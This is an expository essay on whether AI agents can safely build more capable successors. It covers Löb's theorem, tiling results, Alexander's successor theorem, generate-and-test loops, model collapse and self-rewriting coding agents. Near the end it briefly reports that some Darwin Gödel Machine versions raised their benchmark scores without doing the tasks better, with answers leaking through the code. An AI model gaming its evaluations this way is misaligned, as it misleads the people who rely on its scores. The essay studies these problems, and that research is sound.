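Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, all but rules out a proof by an agent that its successor can be trusted. Let T be a proof system that covers basic arithmetic, and let S be any statement. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can already prove S. A system can therefore prove that its own proof of a statement would be correct only when it can already prove the statement.

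The theorem follows from another of Gödel's results, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add to T the axiom "S is false", and call the larger system T⁺. T⁺ can conclude that T does not prove S.
3. Adding "S is false" to T leads to a contradiction only if T proves S. So T⁺ can conclude that T⁺ is consistent.
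4. By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So T⁺ is inconsistent, which means that T proves S.

The agent wants to prove that if the successor proves an action is at least as good as the default, then it is. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this in general only if it can already prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the default, whether or not the successor has a proof. The default would then have to be the worst thing the successor could do, which is not true of any sensible default.

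So the agent can't approve a successor that uses the same proof system, even if that successor is obviously safe. In this model, keeping the same code counts as choosing a successor, so the agent can't justify that by this argument either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

An agent can still approve a successor with a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of mathematics, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way.

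Fallenstein and Soares find this approach unsatisfactory. An agent could start with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ and have a million rewrites, which might be plenty in practice, but it would be odd for its confidence in mathematics to depend on how many rewrites it had left.

A weaker proof system does not necessarily make a successor less capable. T₀ is enough for nearly all the mathematics that people do, so going from T₇ to T₆ would rarely matter, and the successor might be a thousand times faster. But this line of successors eventually reaches one that cannot certify the next.

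### The procrastination paradox

If an agent assumes, as an extra axiom, that its own proof system can be trusted, the system becomes inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares give an example of what could go wrong that doesn't depend on the details of formal logic.

Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its future self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will be pressed later. Since it trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way and that it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

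A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that this reasoning has no base case, since each agent relies on the next and none of them has to act. If the universe is finite, or the first agent limits how long its successors can pass the task on, some agent eventually has to press the button. The commenter doubts that agents could pass the task on forever in real life.

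That is probably right about buttons, but the example still shows why agents can't get round the Löbian obstacle by trusting themselves more. An agent that uses the standard axioms and can't prove that its successor is trustworthy can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the two problems as opposite sides of a single problem. An agent that trusts its own reasoning too little rejects rewrites that are obviously safe, while one that trusts it too much can convince itself to make terrible decisions.

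### Ways round the obstacle

An agent can do better by trusting its successor about fewer things. Fallenstein and Soares describe an endless series of sound proof systems in which each system proves that the next one's theorems are true, but only theorems saying that something holds at every moment, where a computer could check any given moment. "The AI never destroys the world" can take this form, so an agent can preserve such a guarantee through any number of rewrites. No agent in the series can justify waiting by citing its successor's proof that "the button eventually gets pressed", because that statement does not have the required form.

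An agent could also use probabilities instead of proofs. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues still had the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves some positive results for agents that maximize expected utility. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, and a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them.

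Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation at the start. It has no reason to modify itself, provided that its environment rewards it for what it does and not for how it thinks. This is easy to prove but not very informative, because the agent knows everything its later self will do. Another of their agents decides what to do as each situation arises, so it has to trust decisions it hasn't made yet. They prove that this agent also has no reason to modify itself, but they need much stronger assumptions. One is that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation. Another is that the agent either judges the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice, or overestimates it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

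*Tiling* theorems also address only part of the problem. They show that an agent will keep its good properties if it sees no reason to change how it makes decisions, but they don't show that a smarter replacement would have those properties.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about judging future choices. If the agent misjudges the value of its future choice by a small amount, a modification can look better than it should by at most that amount, because the later steps of the proof don't magnify the error. The error still has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, and the relaxed proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

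Demski and colleagues hope to build on logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A logical inductor can be wrong about such statements, but no betting strategy that is easy to compute can exploit it for unlimited gains. The method suits an agent that has its successor's code but not the time to work out everything the code will do. Demski and colleagues call their results sketches, and expect even the improved versions to be "woefully unrealistic".

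The simplest way around the obstacle is to prevent the system from modifying its proof checker. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that self-modifying systems should have to supply a proof with every change, and that progress in software verification and language models makes this idea worth revisiting. A system could then change a great deal while provably keeping certain properties. If people maintain the checker and the system can't change it, the system never has to prove that the checker is sound. People have to trust it instead, as mathematicians already trust their proof-checking software.

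A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about Demski's research, makes a similar suggestion. The commenter thinks the Löbian obstacle matters for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence, but would prefer research on systems whose top level of learning stays fixed while everything below it becomes very powerful. The drawback, as with Yampolskiy's verification module, is that a fixed checker rejects any advance it can't recognise. That may not matter much for a property like "never writes outside its own memory", but it would matter a lot for "is better at science", which nobody knows how to state as a theorem.

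### Alexander's theorem

The Löbian obstacle limits which successors an agent can approve, but does not concern how intelligent they are. Samuel Alexander, a mathematician at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argues for a stronger conclusion in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020). He proves that, under idealised assumptions, an agent that creates a successor by itself and knows that it is truthful must be more intelligent than the successor, by one particular measure.

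The measure uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after all the finite numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Alexander assigns ordinals to certain computer programs.

He wanted a simple stand-in for an AI that can write AIs, so he defined a class of programs in terms of itself. It is the smallest class that contains every program whose outputs all belong to the class. "A program that prints programs" would be too weak a definition, because the programs it prints may not be able to print anything, and "a program that prints programs that print programs" has the same problem one step later. The value of a program in the class is the smallest ordinal greater than the values of all its outputs.

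| Program | Output | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `End` | Nothing | 0 |
| `Print('End')` | The program with value 0 | 1 |
| `Print('Print('End')')` | The program with value 1 | 2 |
| A loop that prints `End`, then `Print('End')`, then `Print('Print('End')')`, and so on forever | One program for each finite value | ω |

`End` belongs to the class because it has no outputs that could break the rule. Each of the other programs belongs because all its outputs belong. The Python program that prints itself is not in the class, because the rule would admit it only if it were already a member. De Blanc's machines are also excluded, because each builds the next model and the sequence never ends. Any chain that starts with a program in the class and goes to its output, then to that program's output, and so on, eventually ends.

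Alexander then scores agents by what they know about these programs. An agent knows a fact if it would eventually list that fact when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows. It also knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. An agent is truthful if everything it knows is true. Its score is the smallest ordinal greater than the value of every program it knows to be in the class.

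Let X be a truthful agent that creates a truthful agent Y, and suppose that X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. The proof that X scores higher than Y goes as follows:

1. Imagine telling Y to spend eternity listing programs that it knows to be in the class.
2. Since X knows Y's code, X can write a program, P, that would print exactly the same list. X only has to paste Y's code into a simulator, and never has to run it.
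3. Since X knows that Y is truthful, X knows that every program on the list is in the class.
4. Everything P outputs is therefore in the class, so P is in the class too, and X knows this.
5. P's value is the smallest ordinal greater than every value on Y's list, which is exactly Y's score. Since X knows that P is in the class, X's score must be higher than P's value, and so higher than Y's score.

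For example, if Y knew only the programs with finite values, Y would score ω. P would print all of those programs, so its value would also be ω, and X would score at least ω + 1.

The theorem also covers self-modification, with Y as the rewritten version of X. It applies to an agent that picks its successor at random from a finite number of designs too, since the agent would have to know that every design was truthful. A truthful agent that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, but the theorem implies that it can't know the copy is truthful, because it would then have to score higher than itself. This limit is much like the Löbian obstacle.

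### Why such a line must end

A descending sequence of ordinals can't go on forever. Someone counting down from ω must first choose a finite number. It can be a trillion, but then at most a trillion steps remain. If each agent in a line of successors knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful, the agents' scores form a descending sequence of ordinals, so the line must end.

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) gives a rigorous version of this result and points out that it is stated without any reference to intelligence. Even someone who rejects the paper's measure of intelligence entirely has to accept that no such line of successors can go on forever.

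This seems to contradict the endless series of proof systems that Fallenstein and Soares describe, in which each system proves that the next can be trusted. But the two results differ in how much each agent trusts its successor. Fallenstein and Soares's agents trust their successors only on statements that something holds at every moment. Alexander's agents accept everything their successors know, including which programs belong to the class, a question no computer can settle by checking one moment at a time. He notes that the known endless chains all use less expressive languages. An agent that needs only limited guarantees from its successor can therefore start an endless chain of successors.

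Alexander compares his result to the Knight-Darwin law in biology. Charles Darwin noticed that even plants that normally fertilise themselves occasionally cross with others. He concluded that no organism fertilises itself for an endless series of generations. In Alexander's version for AI, an endless line of truthful agents, each known by its creator to be truthful, must include some with more than one creator.

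However, the theorem sets no limit on how long a line can last. A line that starts with an infinite score could run for a billion generations. The theorem also does not rule out one agent making a series of ever better agents. Alexander imagines a master agent that does this forever, while keeping every sub-agent less intelligent than itself.

### Two ways out

Two creators can avoid the theorem's limit if each hides part of its work from the other. Suppose X and X′ trust each other, and each secretly writes half of Y's code. Both may then trust Y. Neither can write the program P, because neither knows all of Y's code, so Y may score higher than both. But if a single agent made both X and X′, and could work out what they would build and that it would be truthful, Y must score lower than that agent.

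Alexander takes this as a reason to study groups of AI systems that build successors together. He also suggests that people who worry about losing control of AI might want to limit the variety of AI systems, or even build only one. But the theorem fails to apply here only because X and X′ keep their code secret from each other. If they shared it, each would know all of Y's code and the theorem would apply again. The result therefore reflects the definition of knowledge more than it reflects engineering.

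The other way out is to build a successor without knowing for certain that it is truthful. Alexander argues in the 2019 paper that a designer would presumably know its creation's code, and that if it wanted the creation to be intelligent, it would make sure the creation believed no mathematical falsehoods. He quotes Gödel's remark that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". But a designer could succeed in building a truthful successor without knowing that it had, because having a program's code does not reveal everything the program will do, as the proof about predicting programs shows.

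Suppose X finds a new axiom that it can't prove but thinks is very probably true. If the axiom is true, a successor that accepts it may know about programs with higher values than any X knows about, and so may be more intelligent than X by Alexander's measure. The risk is that the axiom is false, in which case the successor would no longer be truthful. Mathematicians took a similar risk with the standard axioms, whose consistency they can't prove without assuming something stronger.

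A successor can also learn from the outside world. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent accepts that a certain large ordinal exists because it trusts its maths professor. A successor that met such a professor could overtake its parent. Alexander replies that, before comparing the two, one could tell the parent everything the successor has observed. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also improves the parent, so the successor may still have overtaken the parent as it was when it built the successor.

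### Does the measure capture intelligence?

Alexander suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for this measure, and doesn't claim that it is the one true measure of intelligence. He defends it by comparing it to a ladder. An agent that has learned a trick for naming larger ordinals can repeat it, but so can other agents that know the trick. To get well beyond them, it has to invent a new one, which takes creativity and an ability to generalise. No agent can reach the top of the ladder, because no program can list every program in the class and nothing else.

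The proof of his theorem undermines this defence. X scores higher than Y by pasting Y's code into a simulator and relying on Y's truthfulness, which takes no new mathematical ideas. The theorem doesn't even require X to have created Y. A mediocre mathematician who received the code of a brilliant one, along with certain knowledge that everything the brilliant one knows is true, would automatically score higher without understanding the brilliant one's work.

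The measure also gives every agent unlimited time. Alexander accepts that Y may be so much faster than X that X could never feasibly simulate it, and that Y may do better where speed matters. He expects an isolated line of descendants to seem more practical at first, because they are faster and better at solving problems, even as their mathematical knowledge declines. He compares this to a mathematical game in which a hydra seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads but always dies eventually.

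If capability means what a system can do within a stated budget, however, it depends on the problems the system solves within that budget, not on what it could list given unlimited time. Suppose Y proves in an hour a theorem that would take X a thousand years. With unlimited time, X still scores higher because it can write a program that would print everything Y will ever know, but only Y can prove the theorem within a week.

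## How can a process produce something more capable than itself?

None of the arguments so far explains where a successor's extra ability would come from. A general answer is a procedure with four steps:

1. Generate many different candidates.
2. Test each one with an external check.
3. Keep the candidates that pass.
4. Store them, so that nobody has to repeat the search.

A generator and a test can together produce an ability that neither needs to have. A program that writes a working design once in a million attempts is almost useless on its own. With a test that recognises working designs, it will find one after about a million attempts on average, and anyone with a copy can then use that design immediately.

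The length of the search depends on how much each test reveals, and a test that detects partial success lets small improvements add up. For example, a lock with 20 dials of ten digits each has 10²⁰ combinations. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years. If each dial also clicks at the right digit, the dials can be solved one at a time in at most 200 tries.

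Yampolskiy doubts that a universal search could find better minds, because the "No Free Lunch" theorems show that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But nearly all the problems in that average have no pattern, so testing one candidate gives no information about the others. Testing is more informative in real design problems, since a small change to a good program often produces another good program.

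### Natural selection and self-play

In natural selection, mutation and sexual reproduction generate the candidates, survival and reproduction test them, and DNA stores the results. When a patient takes an antibiotic, a few of their billions of bacteria may happen to carry a mutation that protects them. The drug kills the others, and the survivors' descendants inherit the protection.

The immune system uses a faster version of the same process. Certain white blood cells multiply with random mutations in their antibody genes, and the cells whose antibodies bind best to the invader multiply most. Within weeks the antibodies can bind far more tightly than the first ones did. Long-lived memory cells keep the improved genes, so the body can respond quickly if the infection returns.

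The game-playing program AlphaZero chose moves by looking ahead through hundreds of possible continuations, using its neural network to decide which to explore. This search usually found a better move than the network would have picked immediately. Training then adjusted the network to favour the moves the search had found and to predict who would win. The network could then immediately pick moves that had previously required a search, and the next search started from a better network.

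*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) uses self-play to show that a system can improve by training on data it made itself if something independent of the system determines success. In self-play, the rules of the game decided who won, and the network couldn't change them.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

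This procedure is most useful when testing a candidate is much easier than working out a good one directly. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning as a network of points joined by valid steps. Finding a proof means finding a route from the premises to the conclusion, while checking one only requires confirming that each step is valid. If every point offers 10 possible steps and the proof has 12 steps, there are a trillion routes to search but only 12 steps to check.

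In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trace the gap between finding a solution and checking it to the distinction between P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. They write that for many problems finding a solution is provably harder than checking one. Nobody has proved this, as Mahoney pointed out. They also describe two other kinds of gap, between recognising a fact and recalling it, and between appreciating a great novel and writing one.

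Davidson and colleagues measured the gap between recalling facts and checking them by asking GPT 5.4 about old basketball games. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time. When they proposed a score instead, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. Part of this difference is luck, since a random yes or no is right half the time and a random score almost never is.

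In another experiment, researchers trained eight smaller models on invented facts. The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. When the researchers then trained them on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A model that checks its own work may therefore accept answers that it would no longer give.

Self-improvement depends largely on whether a model can pick out the best of several attempts. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested this with tasks that an agent performs by typing commands. A small model made 32 attempts at each task, and other models then chose the attempt they rated most likely to have succeeded. On one benchmark, the frontier model GLM-5.2 closed 65% of the gap between choosing at random and choosing perfectly, while small models closed 41–45%.

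Suppose, for example, that one attempt in five succeeds and that 60% of tasks have at least one success among the 32 attempts. Choosing at random would solve 20% of the tasks, and choosing perfectly would solve 60%. GLM-5.2's choices would solve 46%, and the small models' choices would solve 36–38%. Small models can therefore produce many solutions that they fail to recognise.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A model with four billion parameters used its own feedback to get better at puzzles with two or three people, but it struggled to provide useful feedback on puzzles with six to eight. The obstacle was the model's own judgment, which an external check could have replaced. Eight people allow only 256 possible answers, and a few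 lines of code can test whether each answer makes every knight's statement true and every knave's false.

Self-checking may also bring smaller gains over time. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats improvement as driven by the gap between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to find them, so progress slows as the gap narrows. A sound proof checker doesn't have this problem, because it stays equally reliable however good the model becomes.

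### A proof that nobody had found

In December 2026 Anthropic published a proof by an internal Claude model that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space that keep the origin fixed and respect addition and scaling. For example, rotating three-dimensional space around an axis leaves the axis in place. The axis is an invariant subspace because the rotation maps every point on it to a point on it.

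The question was whether every operator of a standard kind on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles make sense, has an invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no.

Anthropic also released a formal version of the proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three separate checking programs accepted Anthropic's formal proof. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, rather than the broader class of spaces for which mathematicians already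 had counterexamples.

Neither the people who built Claude nor the mathematicians whose work it learned from had solved the problem, so in this respect Claude exceeded them all. The programs that checked the proof couldn't have found it, since they only apply fixed rules to one step at a time. Anyone can now use the result without repeating the search.

A simple loop of writing and checking proofs can settle open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 353 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent resolved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent that only alternated between writing and checking proofs resolved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest problems.

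The failures also cost money. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't revealed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

A proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives a natural-looking formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, but the formal version allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

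The same post examines 290 results that OpenAI published with formal code in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. The checking software has also had a bug that affected its reliability, which is a good reason to run several independent checkers.

### A model that learns only from itself

Suppose that a language model writes a large amount of text and a successor trains to match it. Let Q be the parent's probabilities for each possible text and R the successor's. Zenil and colleagues write the successor's average error as

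H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the parent's text is, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor's probabilities differ from the parent's, and is zero only when they are the same. The best successor by this standard is therefore an exact copy. If the copy is imperfect, nothing in the training makes its differences from the parent improvements.

The data-processing inequality explains what such a model can't gain. Suppose that Y carries some information about X, and that a procedure calculates Z from Y alone. Then

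I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, called mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. If X is the temperature outside and Y a thermometer reading, no calculation based only on the reading can reveal more about the temperature than the reading does. Similarly, a model's own writing can't contain more information about the world than the data and other inputs it has received.

Like the Kolmogorov bounds, this inequality sets a ceiling without showing how close to it a system already is. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a list of n numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 in a random position. The whole list reveals the position of the 1, which takes log₂ n bits to specify. A learner that has time to inspect only b of the entries gains, on average,

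log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b)

bits. For a list of 1,024 entries, this is 5.5 bits after inspecting half of them and ten bits after inspecting them all. The list is the same throughout, but the learner can use more of what it contains.

Proof checkers help in this way. The answer to the invariant subspace problem already followed from the axioms of mathematics, but nobody had been able to derive it. An experiment can provide more, because its result may contain information about the world that the system did not have in any form.

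A check also steers training toward correct answers. In STaR, the model trains only on reasoning that led to correct answers, and the improvement comes from this selection. If 10% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, the goal of the same training without a check would be to match that 10% rate.

### How much outside data does a model need?

Zenil and colleagues use a simple model to show how outside data can correct a system that otherwise learns from itself. Let P be the correct probabilities and Qₜ the model's probabilities in generation t. Each new generation is a weighted average of the two:

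Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

where αₜ is the weight on outside data. After t generations, the remaining fraction of the original error is the product

βₜ = (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) … (1 − αₜ₋₁)

For example, suppose a model gives a fair coin a 70% chance of landing heads, an error of 20 percentage points. If each new generation gives outside data a weight of 10%, the next generation gives heads a 68% chance, and the one after that 66.2%. After ten generations, 0.9¹⁰ or about 35% of the error remains, so the model gives heads a 57% chance.

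The weight can also shrink over time. The table shows how much of the original error remains under four patterns.

| Weight on outside data in successive generations | After 1 generation | After 9 | After 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% every time | 90% | 39% | 0.003% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 75% | 55% | 50.5% |

In the third row, the weight falls towards zero but the error still disappears, because the sum of the weights grows without limit. In the fourth row, the weights shrink too quickly, and half the error remains. A system can therefore rely less and less on outside data and still eliminate its error, as long as the weight doesn't shrink too quickly.

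This process can bring a model closer to P but never beyond it. If P represents human writing, the model can at best imitate it perfectly. To exceed its sources, a model needs a way to select the better outputs or to learn something the sources don't contain.

### Model collapse and how to avoid it

A model that learns only from a limited sample of its own outputs can also get worse. Suppose each generation produces N outputs, and the next generation uses their frequencies as its probabilities. Zenil and colleagues measure variety as the chance that two random outputs differ. Each generation loses, on average, 1/N of this variety. With 100 outputs per generation, 37% of the original variety remains after 100 generations, and less than 1% after 500. Once a rare output fails to appear in a sample, it never returns. Biologists use the same formula for genetic drift, the random loss of genetic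 variety in small populations.

This is a simple case of model collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the findings on larger models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues found that repeated training on unfiltered outputs distorts what a model produces and makes some kinds of output disappear. Later work found that even a small share of generated data can be harmful. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) adds that errors from early generations can persist through later rounds of training.

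However, researchers have prevented or limited collapse by adding generated data to the original data instead of replacing it, and by mixing in enough fresh real data.

Filtering a model's outputs can also keep it from getting worse when it is retrained on them. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own images. Without a filter, the images became badly degraded. When a separate verifier removed poor images before each round, the generator's final digits looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

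The verifier supplied knowledge that the generator lacked. Yi and colleagues prove, for a simple statistical model, that the generator's estimates eventually converge on the centre of the verifier's knowledge. The generator can improve a great deal, but if the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse as the generator's estimates take on that bias.

### Testing a successor at tasks the tester can't do

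A program can't always determine whether its successor is better. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it plays perfect chess, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Given any program A, we could write a program B that first runs A and then, if A stops, plays perfect chess. B plays perfect chess exactly when A stops, so checking B would tell us whether A stops.

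Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid this problem. The theorem also matters less when capability is defined with a time limit. To find out whether a successor can solve a certain problem within an hour, the parent can run it for an hour and check the answer.

Yampolskiy also argues that no change is strictly an improvement, because a gain in one area always means a loss in another. This is too strong, since a routine can give the same answers in half the time without any such loss. But many changes involve trade-offs. Suppose a successor's score rises from 60 to 90 at chess and falls from 80 to 70 at poker. Its weighted average rises only if chess counts for more than a quarter of the total, and game results don't determine how much chess should count. An agent with enough storage can avoid the choice by keeping both versions and using each for the game it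 plays better.

Even a fairly accurate test can accept mostly unhelpful changes if helpful ones are rare. Suppose ten out of 1,000 proposed changes help, and a test passes 90% of the helpful ones and 5% of the others. It will pass nine helpful changes and about 50 others, so roughly 85% of the accepted changes won't help. A second, equally accurate test that makes different mistakes would leave about eight helpful changes and two or three others. Yampolskiy worries that small errors could build up over many generations until a system misjudges its own successors.

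Tests can also stop being informative. Checkers is a solved game, so once a program plays perfectly, no checkers result can show that its successor is better. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), an internal Anthropic model completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. This was the last unsolved problem on a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges in formal mathematics, which leaves none for later systems.

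There are several ways to test a successor at tasks that the tester can't do:

- **Work backwards from the answer.** A tester can set Mahoney's factoring problem by multiplying two large primes. It then has the answer, even though it couldn't have found it.
- **Compare versions directly.** A match between parent and successor produces a winner even if nobody watching understands the moves. The successor might beat its parent but lose to an older version, as in rock-paper-scissors, so it should play many earlier versions.
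- **Use a weaker checker.** *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models at judging proofs, though up to 25% less consistent. With specialised prompts, some smaller models did as well as a frontier model. However, mistakes by a far more capable successor might be harder to spot.
- **Wait for the outcome.** A tester that can't predict next month's weather can still compare a successor's forecast with what happens.

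### Where external checks are scarce

External checks are most common in mathematics, games and much of programming. Other fields have few, and generating more candidates doesn't help much if nobody can tell which are good. Zenil and colleagues point out that generating candidates has become so easy that the bottleneck is moving towards deciding which ones to keep.

In science, the external check is often an experiment, which may take months and cost millions. A scientist also has to decide what to measure, which instruments to build and which patterns are just measurement errors. A long-term strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then it is hard to tell how much of the result was luck. The quality of a novel has no objective measure, although readers' preferences provide some evidence.

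Zenil and colleagues conclude that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", by which they mean building and testing explicit structures such as programs, equations and causal models. Their definition includes any neural network that can do this, and they accept that current systems such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra already do some of it. Their argument therefore applies to models that only imitate their own outputs, not to agents that write programs, run them and keep the ones that work.

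A more general difficulty is that a system that keeps expanding its abilities will also need new tests. If it writes those tests itself, it may choose ones that favour what it already does well. An independent check can reveal this bias only if the results of the new tests are meant to predict something outside the system, such as which version will win a game or which drug will cure more patients.

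## What have agents that rewrite their own code achieved?

Researchers have tested self-rewriting agents mainly on programming, because a computer can often run a program's tests in minutes and because an agent needs programming skill to edit its own harness, the code around its foundation model. They have usually kept the model itself fixed. Some of these agents have more than doubled their scores. It is harder to tell whether they also became better at improving themselves, and only a few experiments have tested this.

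### STOP and Gödel Agent

According to *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), the first agents to modify their own harness were STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer) and Gödel Agent, both from 2024. In STOP, an improver writes other programs, and the quality of those programs determines how the improver changes. Gödel Agent is a single system that both does tasks and rewrites itself. It rewrites itself by monkey patching, or replacing parts of a program while it runs, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

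Both designs let the system change its own improver. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the weakness of these designs is that their tasks did not always require the skills needed for self-improvement. For example, an agent that gets better at answering science questions may be no better at editing Python.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses tests where the original Gödel machine required proofs, avoids this mismatch by making programming the task. It starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

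1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of the parent's attempts at programming tasks and suggests one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and the more promising versions go on to larger sets of tasks.

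The archive lets the system return to versions that are not currently the best. The chance of picking a version is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where s is its score as a fraction and n is the number of working children it already has. A version that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick it. This turned out to be useful. Two ancestors of the best version scored worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only the leader would have abandoned them.

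On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the score rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent could only view or overwrite whole files. Its descendants could view selected lines and replace short passages. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. The foundation model's parameters never changed. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees.

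These scores may overstate the agents' ability. The best version scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used to compare versions, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours versions that were lucky as well as good. Some versions also raised their score without doing the task any better. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), a security study, found that the code accidentally leaked answers, which may have inflated the results, though it is unclear by how much.

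### How much of the gain came from a better improver?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues assumed that a better programmer is also better at reprogramming itself. They tested this by running a variant of the system in which the first agent, unchanged, wrote every new version. The table compares this variant with the full system and two other variants.

| Variant | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
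| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always branch from the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always branch from the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the improver was frozen so that it never got better, the score rose by 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and by 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. So a frozen improver could account for roughly 60% of the gain.

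The remaining 40% is evidence that later versions were better improvers. In the full system, 41 of the 80 new versions could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 when the first agent made every change. This is also evidence, because an improver that breaks its successors less often is better in at least that respect.

The evidence is limited because such searches depend partly on luck. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The ten-point gap between the full system and the frozen improver is much larger than this variation, but the frozen improver's results may vary more between runs.

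### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues found only a weak connection between how well an agent programs and how well its best descendants do. They measured the correlation between an agent's score when the system chose whether to branch from it and the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, a similar system, the correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none.

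Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up every task that anyone in the clade has attempted and calculates the fraction solved:

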